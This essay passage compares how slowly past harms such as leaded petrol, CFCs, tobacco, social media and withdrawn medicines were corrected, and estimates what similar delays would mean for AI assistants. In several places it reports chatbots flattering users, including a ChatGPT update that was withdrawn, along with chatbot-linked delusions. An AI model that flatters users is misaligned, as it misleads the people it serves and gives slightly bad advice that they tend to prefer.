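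Lead was finally removed from petrol because of a different pollution problem. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share in Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruins converters. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in all petrol, on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a court threw the rule out. An appeal court restored it in 1976, reasoning that the law allowed regulators to act before a harm was certain.

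The strongest evidence came three years later, when Herbert Needleman measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had lower IQs, by about five points. Manufacturers called this difference small, and no parent could have noticed it in one child. But IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a five-point drop in everyone's score would raise the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cut the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent. Among a million children, 25,000 more would be severely disadvantaged.

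A scientist quoted in The Conversation said it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Correction was quick once it began. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The average child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. This did not help people who had already grown up with the lead, because most of the damage it does to a child's brain is permanent.

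Most of this account comes from a history that is not neutral, because Needleman co-wrote it and was a target of the industry's attacks. But the historian Kovarik (2005) also finds in *ETHYL* that the industry ignored early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it.

Competition did not get lead out of petrol either, although an alternative existed. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the fuel. Four years later he told reporters that only lead would work. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

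### CFCs

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The harm would therefore have been diffuse, because almost everyone would have faced a slightly higher risk of cancer and nobody could have traced a particular tumour to CFCs.

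The chronology in *Ozone and CFC's* shows how governments responded. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer that required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole.

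Writers disagree about how impressive the ozone response was. It took thirteen years, so it was not the "immediate global response" that *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes, but it was much faster than the responses to asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Governments had agreed on a treaty framework before the Antarctic hole was known, but the 1974 calculations had not predicted the hole, and without it the cuts might have come much later.

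It was also lucky that the British had been recording ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s for general scientific reasons. When ozone declined, they had decades of earlier readings for comparison. Nobody had such a record of lead in human blood from before leaded petrol, which is why Kehoe could call the contaminated level natural.

DuPont made both CFCs and lead additives for petrol, so its behaviour is a useful comparison. It produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed further regulation through the early 1980s. By 1986 it said it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A rule that forced customers to switch would also create sales for DuPont's replacements. On lead, a DuPont representative told Needleman over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer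 additive because its economists expected sales of leaded petrol to level off. This account relies on Needleman's memory of a late evening, but it fits what the company did.

The treaty was also easy to tighten. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which many scientists considered too weak. But it also required governments to review the evidence regularly, and in 1990 and 1992 they used those reviews to move to a complete phase-out by 1996. The weak rule, with its required reviews, did more than a strict rule could have done if countries had spent another five years negotiating it.

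CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so they keep damaging the ozone layer after emissions stop. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066, 92 years after the first warning.

### Social media and teenagers

Social media is the closest of these cases to AI assistants. The companies run the product on their own servers, change it constantly, hold most of the data about its effects, and earn more when people use it longer. The harm is also disputed, as harms from AI probably will be, because randomised trials tend to find small or conflicting effects.

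*Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation after *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use and had hidden the risks.

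Juries reached verdicts in other cases first. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A New Mexico jury found that Meta harms children's mental health and safety, in violation of state law (Fortune, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

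These verdicts did not end the scientific argument. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) contends that experts keep rejecting the premise behind them. But a jury can decide one person's case while researchers still disagree about the average teenager.

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The settlement covers 47 states, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

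- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on use between midnight and 6 am, which also needs a parent's permission to lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours;
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters;
- an independent auditor who reports regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day.

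Meta has to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Jackson (2026) estimates in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the settlement will cost Meta about three months' profit. The payments alone would therefore give Meta little reason to change its product, so the design rules matter more.

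The condition about other platforms addresses Meta's argument that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. A company that acts alone to protect them may lose users without making them much safer, as the flattering assistant's developer would if it reformed while its competitors did not. Under the agreement, if Meta's rivals join, Meta's own limits tighten to one hour a day and a block from 10 pm to 7 am, and the states get more money. Meta has therefore given the states a financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube.

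Critics objected to the agreement. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that offering a feed without personalised recommendations would do little, because few users change default settings. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, complained to Ortutay and colleagues that the agreement lets Meta define harm. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted the trial to continue so that the public could hear what Meta knew and when.

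The settlement counts as a decisive action, but it is too early to say whether fewer teenagers will suffer. The auditor's reports should help answer that, if they measure teenagers' health as well as Meta's compliance.

Lawsuits by individuals and schools have continued, but as in the chatbot lawsuits, companies keep settling before a jury can decide. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with two teenage plaintiffs in October, one after jury selection had begun, and that Snap settled with both on 2 November.

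American states began suing cigarette companies in 1994, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. That litigation took four years, not much longer than the three years for Meta, but the states had waited far longer to sue. They sued the cigarette companies 44 years after there was strong evidence that smoking was harmful, and Meta two years after the newspaper reports on Instagram.

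### Medicines, where somebody is always watching

Governments monitor medicines far more closely than most consumer products. Manufacturers must usually pass on reports of side effects, doctors and patients can send in their own, and regulators search the reports for patterns. Governments built much of this system after the thalidomide disaster, in which about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects after their mothers took the sedative. Medicines therefore show roughly what permanent monitoring can achieve.

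Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined drugs that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. In a quarter of cases it was a year or less, and in another quarter 15 years or more. The interval did not consistently shorten over the 60 years, although communications and medical records improved greatly.

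In 72 per cent of the 462 drug withdrawals, the evidence was individual case reports rather than controlled studies, so regulators were often willing to act on evidence that a court would find weak. But other countries often did not follow. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Action on leaded petrol was also slow to spread, and New Zealand did not begin its phase-down until 14 years after the EPA's first moves against lead.

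*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 later received a safety action, meaning a withdrawal (three drugs), a prominent new warning on the label or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years.

These two medians can't be added or averaged, because one is measured from a reported reaction and the other from approval. Harm may continue after either period ends, since doctors may go on prescribing a drug after its label changes. But both medians are far shorter than the times from warning to action in the first table, so organised monitoring probably saves decades.

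The speed of correction still depends heavily on the type of harm. Thalidomide caused limb deformities that doctors hardly ever saw otherwise, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug within two weeks of a paediatrician's warning in November 1961. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway. The FDA approved it in 1999, a large trial found the first clear sign of trouble in 2000, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx is the better guide to diffuse harms, and correction took five years even with a regulator, a large trial and a single manufacturer.

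### What separates fast corrections from slow ones

Five conditions seem to favour a fast correction: a measurable signal, few producers, a cheap substitute, a standing monitor, and no organised effort to deny the harm. The table shows how far each of the five cases met them.

| Harm | Measurable signal | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Standing monitor | Organised denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
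| CFCs | Ozone levels | Yes | For spray cans at once, for refrigerators later | Yes, since the 1950s | Until about 1986 |
| Leaded petrol | Lead in blood | Yes | Alcohol blends, at a higher price | Only from 1976 | Over 40 years |
| Asbestos | A rare cancer, decades late | Yes | For some uses from the 1940s | No | Several decades |
| Tobacco | Lung cancer, decades late | Yes | None that most smokers wanted | Death records only | Over 40 years |
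| Social media | Disputed | Yes | None for most teenagers | No | Companies dispute the evidence |

Industry concentration cannot explain the differences in correction time, because all five industries were concentrated. Concentration makes rules easier to enforce, and DuPont's change of mind mattered a lot because the company was so large. But concentration also makes denial easier to organise. The heads of the main American cigarette companies met in December 1953, agreed on a joint response to the cancer research, and soon set up a shared research body. A thousand competing firms would have found that harder.

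Ongoing monitoring looks more important, partly because it makes harm harder to deny. Kehoe dominated lead research while the industry paid for nearly all the measurements. Once national surveys began in 1976, anyone could compare blood lead with petrol sales, and *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the two fell together. In Antarctica, independent ozone readings came first, and manufacturers never had a similar chance to decide what a normal level was.

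A substitute helps most when the company that causes the harm can profit from the substitute. Alcohol blends did not shorten the use of leaded petrol, because Ethyl did not sell them. The balance changed when General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, which set one powerful industry against another. Asbestos had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, but Gee and Greenberg report that industry cartels held them back.

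Public attention also affects how quickly governments act. In 1982 a British television documentary followed a woman of 47 who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos plant, and the government tightened its asbestos rules within two years. In April 1983, after an intense campaign and with an election approaching, British ministers took no more than half an hour to accept a newly published recommendation to move to lead-free petrol, which they had ruled out two years earlier. Scientists had published more research in those two years, but the political change was much larger.

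Five cases are too few to show how much each of the five conditions matters. CFCs met nearly all of the conditions, so the fast response could be due to any one of them or to the combination. Medicines provide some independent evidence that monitoring matters, but they also go through an approval process that none of the other products had, and doctors can usually prescribe another drug instead.

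### What the record leaves out

Asbestos workers sometimes told visitors that the dust could not be very dangerous, because so many retired colleagues came to the annual pensioners' party. This reasoning, which Gee and Greenberg call the "pensioners' party fallacy", left out the workers whom asbestos had killed. A list of historical harms has a similar fault, because it includes only harms that were large enough, and lasted long enough, for somebody to write their history.

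The list omits harms that nobody noticed. A food additive of the 1950s could have slightly lowered children's concentration and disappeared when manufacturers changed their recipes, without anyone knowing. Similarly, a lender could replace a biased credit model without ever discovering the bias. Leaving out such cases makes institutions look more successful than they are, because every harm on the list is one that they eventually found.

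Harms that companies or governments corrected quickly are missing too, which makes institutions look slower than they are. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days, and few people would remember it if the company had not published an explanation. In 1970 and 1971, scientists feared that fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Airlines bought only a handful, mostly for reasons unrelated to ozone, and the worry is now mentioned mainly at the start of CFC chronologies.

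Because of these omissions, very different histories can leave the same record. Suppose there were 100 diffuse harms. Companies fixed 60 within two years and everyone forgot them, 25 took 50 years to correct and became famous, and 15 went unnoticed. A historian would find 25 cases with an average correction time of 50 years, though most harms were corrected within two. Now suppose that companies fixed only 15 quickly and 60 went unnoticed. The historian would find the same 25 cases and the same average, though most harms were never corrected.

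A list of past harms also omits warnings that proved wrong, and the 1922 warning about lead looks credible now because it was right. In the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as needless regulation, and judged only four to be false alarms. That suggests unnecessary rules are rarer than industry often claims. But their count covers only cases where somebody had regulated or complained, so it leaves out the many wrong warnings that everybody ignored.

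*Late lessons from early warnings* deliberately selected cases in which governments had neglected warnings. The dates in such histories can therefore show how long correction may take when companies resist it and nobody is measuring the harm, but they cannot give the average for all diffuse harms.

The study by Downing and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it began with a complete list of products. It included the 151 drugs without a safety action as well as the 71 with one, so harms that the FDA dealt with in a few months were as likely to appear as those that took ten years. It could not include harms that regulators had not found by early 2017, and some of the 151 drugs may have harmful effects that doctors mistake for ordinary illness. The median of 4.2 years is therefore probably too low for drug harms in general.

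## What past correction times imply for AI

Regulators typically took about six years to withdraw a harmful medicine, while the harms from smoking and asbestos took most of a century to reduce. With AI, the damage from a delay of either length would depend on how many people use it in the meantime and how heavily they rely on it.

### How fast people are taking up AI

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and the company had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026. At that rate, the number doubles about every 20 months. The two figures may not be fully comparable because, according to CTV News, the billion users OpenAI announced in summer 2026 included users of its other products, such as the programming tool Codex.

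ChatGPT's growth has also been uneven. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million users at the end of March 2025, so the number was then doubling about every nine months. Growth later slowed, and The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was only nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after its target date. It then gained 200 million users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), so use has not levelled off yet. The total of 1.2 billion is still only about a seventh of the world's population.

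Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had adopted generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly over comparable periods. The report also gives a Microsoft estimate of only 28.3 per cent for the United States, which puts it 24th among countries.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts AI adoption in the United States at 62 per cent in May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of those users used AI every week, but only a quarter used it every day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI assisted only 1 to 7 per cent of all American work hours in late 2024.

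### How fast organisations are taking it up

Organisations started from a lower base. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey and found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure counts all firms equally. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32 per cent. Most adopters (57 per cent) used AI in three functions or fewer, and job cuts were rare, at 2 per cent.

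Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), compares two more sources and explains that they address different questions.

| Source | Businesses counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | All US firms, counted equally | 18% |
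| Bonney and colleagues | All US firms, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Ramp, a corporate card company | Its own US customers, if they paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms of executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| McKinsey, a consulting firm | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90% |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey provides little evidence about small firms. High adoption also didn't mean heavy use. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

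Organisational use is nevertheless growing about as fast as ChatGPT. According to Census survey data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the end of September 2026, a rate that would double it in about 21 months. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent, so a sector with strict rules is not lagging. Earlier growth is harder to measure because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, as Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

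### The dispute over the figures

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the spread of ChatGPT with that of household technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens. The time a successful technology needed to reach 70 per cent of American households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. On that trend, a technology released in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10 per cent of households and ten and a half to reach 30 per cent. Ten per cent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 per cent did about six months later.

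Epoch AI acknowledges that it was comparing individuals with households. A family in 1910 also had to pay for wiring before it could use electricity, whereas ChatGPT users needed only a web browser. That helps explain the speed of ChatGPT's spread but doesn't change it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. They find the comparison misleading because social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

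They add that when home internet access was slow and expensive, people used it a little at first and learned to use it safely as they used it more. AI users get new capabilities as soon as companies release them, so they don't have this period of gradual learning.

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". Early adopters show others what a tool can do, and those who try it keep using it only if they find it useful. This process could also correct some harms, since people drop tools that work badly for them. But it works only when they can tell, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

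Much of this dispute is about whether to count users or measure how much they use AI. Epoch AI also found that most people used it lightly. In April 2025 only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT users paid for it, and the rest mainly had weaker models. But use is getting heavier. Epoch AI estimates that the text processed per user plausibly grew more than tenfold in 2024, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of task they use it for. If a harm depends on hours of use, counting users will understate how fast it grows.

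### Personal harms and organisational harms

Harms from personal use, such as flattery and wrong answers about voting, spread as fast as people take up chatbots. Harms from organisational use, such as biased hiring, spread more slowly because organisations must first change how they make decisions.

The evidence on jobs fits this distinction. Bonney and colleagues found that employment declines were associated with firms building AI into their business functions and operations. Once they accounted for those changes, employees' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with declines. This is a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking may have been more eager to automate.

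The line between personal and institutional use of AI is blurred, because a loan officer who pastes applications into a personal chatbot could expose applicants to a biased model long before the bank buys one.

Slow adoption helps institutions most when the correction lag is short. Suppose use of a harmful product rises steadily for three years, then stays at its full level until correction comes six years after launch. Total exposure equals 4.5 years of full use. If use takes 20 years to reach its full level, the same lag produces only 0.9 years of full use, a fifth as much. With a 70-year lag, the totals are 68.5 and 60 years, so slow adoption makes little difference.

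### Two estimates

The exposure model can now use lags from past cases. Suppose an update introduces a fault into an assistant that has 1.2 billion users and will level off at 2.4 billion, and the fault harms one user in 1,000 each year. The harm rate and the 2.4 billion ceiling are assumptions. The table shows how many people the fault would harm before correction, depending on how fast the number of users doubles.

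| Lag taken from | Years | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 20 months | Doubling every 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 6 | 13.9 million | 13.3 million | 12.2 million |
| CFCs | 21 | 50 million | 49 million | 48 million |
| Leaded petrol | 58 | 139 million | 138 million | 137 million |
| Tobacco | 70 | 167 million | 167 million | 166 million |

An assistant growing at ChatGPT's recent rate would harm about 13 million people if correction took as long as it did in medicine, and about 167 million if it took as long as it did for tobacco. Growth has little effect on these totals because the assistant doubles only once more before levelling off. Each additional year of delay would harm another 2.4 million people.

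These totals depend heavily on the assumed harm rate. If only one user in 100 asked for risky advice, the totals would shrink by a factor of 100, but the tobacco-like lag would still harm more than 12 times as many people as the medicine-like one.

Both lags leave out the time before anyone noticed the harm. The tobacco estimate also treats correction as sudden, although Americans gave up smoking gradually. A particular fault in an AI model is unlikely to last 70 years, since developers replace models every year or so, but a feature that attracts customers, such as flattery, can survive many replacements. The long lag is therefore plausible only for harms that come from what makes a product popular.

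### Which past cases AI resembles

Chatbots most resemble social media, which suggests that correcting their harms would take well over a decade. The Meta settlement came 15 years after the first warning about teenagers, and the harm may not have decreased yet.

Medicines are a more hopeful comparison, but AI has no equivalent of the system for reporting side effects. AI companies can see their users' conversations, which is more than a drug company can see of its patients, but nobody outside the companies monitors those conversations continuously. The 13 million estimate therefore describes what might happen if governments built a similar system for AI, not a forecast for present institutions.

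AI companies have so far been more open than the cigarette and lead industries were, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published unflattering figures about their own products. But this openness may not last if evidence starts to threaten their revenue.

For biased hiring or lending, CFCs are a better comparison than social media, because a regulator could build a long record like the British ozone readings. It could send lenders the same invented applications every year and compare the results for different groups. It would have to start early, because if a model was already biased when the record began, the record would show no change.

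### Whether corrections have become faster

Across the five historical cases, the time between warning and decisive action seems to have shortened, from 86 years for asbestos to 13 for CFCs and 15 for social media. Some of this pattern could arise because a list of completed corrections can include recent harms only if they were corrected quickly. If a harm that scientists first warned about in 2000 takes 60 years to correct, it cannot appear on such a list until 2060.

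Medicines are a better test, because Onakpoya and colleagues examined hundreds of withdrawals and found that the delay before withdrawal did not consistently shorten over 60 years. The same bias should have made recent withdrawals look faster, so this is fairly strong evidence against a general improvement in correction times.

According to Epoch AI's figures, technologies meanwhile came to spread more than twice as fast. Suppose that use of a product rises steadily and its harm takes 20 years to correct. Before correction, people are exposed to the equivalent of five years of full use if the product takes 40 years to reach full use, and 11.5 years if it takes 17. Institutions that correct harms as quickly as before would therefore allow more than twice as much harm.

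Corrections of AI harms have been quick so far. New York's companion chatbot law took effect 27 months after the Danish psychiatrist's warning about delusions, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good three months later. Saved conversations made the harm easier to document, and replacing a model is much easier than replacing the pipes and roofs that contain asbestos. But ChatGPT is only four years old, so the record cannot yet include any harms from it that take longer than that to correct, including any that take 20 years.

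### Sorting the harms

A harm is likely to bring a fast response if people can see it and trace it to a product. The damage from a slow response depends mostly on how reversible the harm is. The table applies these three tests to the main harms discussed so far.

| Harm | Spreads through | Visible? | Traceable to a product? | Reversible? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about voting | Personal use | Yes, if someone tests for them | Yes | In time for the next election | Good |
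| Delusions and suicidal crises | Personal use | Yes, to families | Often | Not for the dead | Fairly good |
| Biased hiring and lending | Organisations | Not to applicants | Yes, by testing the model | Mostly | Fair, with compulsory tests |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Organisations | Yes, in statistics | Disputed | Partly | Uncertain |
| Flattery and slightly bad advice | Personal use | Seldom to users | In experiments | Mostly | Poor |
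| Gradual loss of skills | Both | Only slowly | With difficulty | Partly | Poor |
| Closure of local newspapers | Personal use | Yes | Disputed | Hardly | Poor |

The record supports optimism about severe harms that people can recognise, such as those caused by thalidomide. Chatbot delusions were harder to recognise, but they led to new models and new laws within about three years. Wrong answers about voting are easier still to recognise, because an auditor can compare each one with an official source. Users are also somewhat wary. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of Americans were in households that used AI to find information, but only 14 per cent trusted that information.

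People hurt by biased hiring and lending cannot see the bias, but organisations are adopting AI slowly enough for regulators to catch many faults early. The EU has already used up some of that time by postponing its high-risk rules until December 2027. If the share of US businesses using AI kept doubling every 21 months, it would rise from about a quarter to about 40 per cent by then. Adoption in Europe may follow a different path, but a 16-month delay is long at either pace.

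Entry-level jobs are a harder case because researchers can see the change but disagree about its cause. Stanford HAI reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 per cent since 2024. AI could be the cause, but so could a general slowdown in technology hiring. People who miss the first two years of a career may never fully catch up, so waiting until economists agree could harm them.

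Flattery and the gradual loss of skills give the least reason for optimism. They can spread as fast as chatbots do, users often enjoy the product that harms them, and a small average effect is hard to notice in any one person. Loss of skills resembles the harm from leaded petrol, which lowered children's IQ by a few points each. Stanford HAI mentions recent evidence that heavy reliance on AI may slow long-term skill development. Because 62 per cent of Americans already use generative AI, researchers measuring the effect will find it harder each year to recruit people who have never used it.

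Researchers can count newspaper closures each year, but they will take longer to separate the effect of chatbots from that of social media and falling advertising. By then, many papers will have closed for good, though better evidence could still justify helping the rest.
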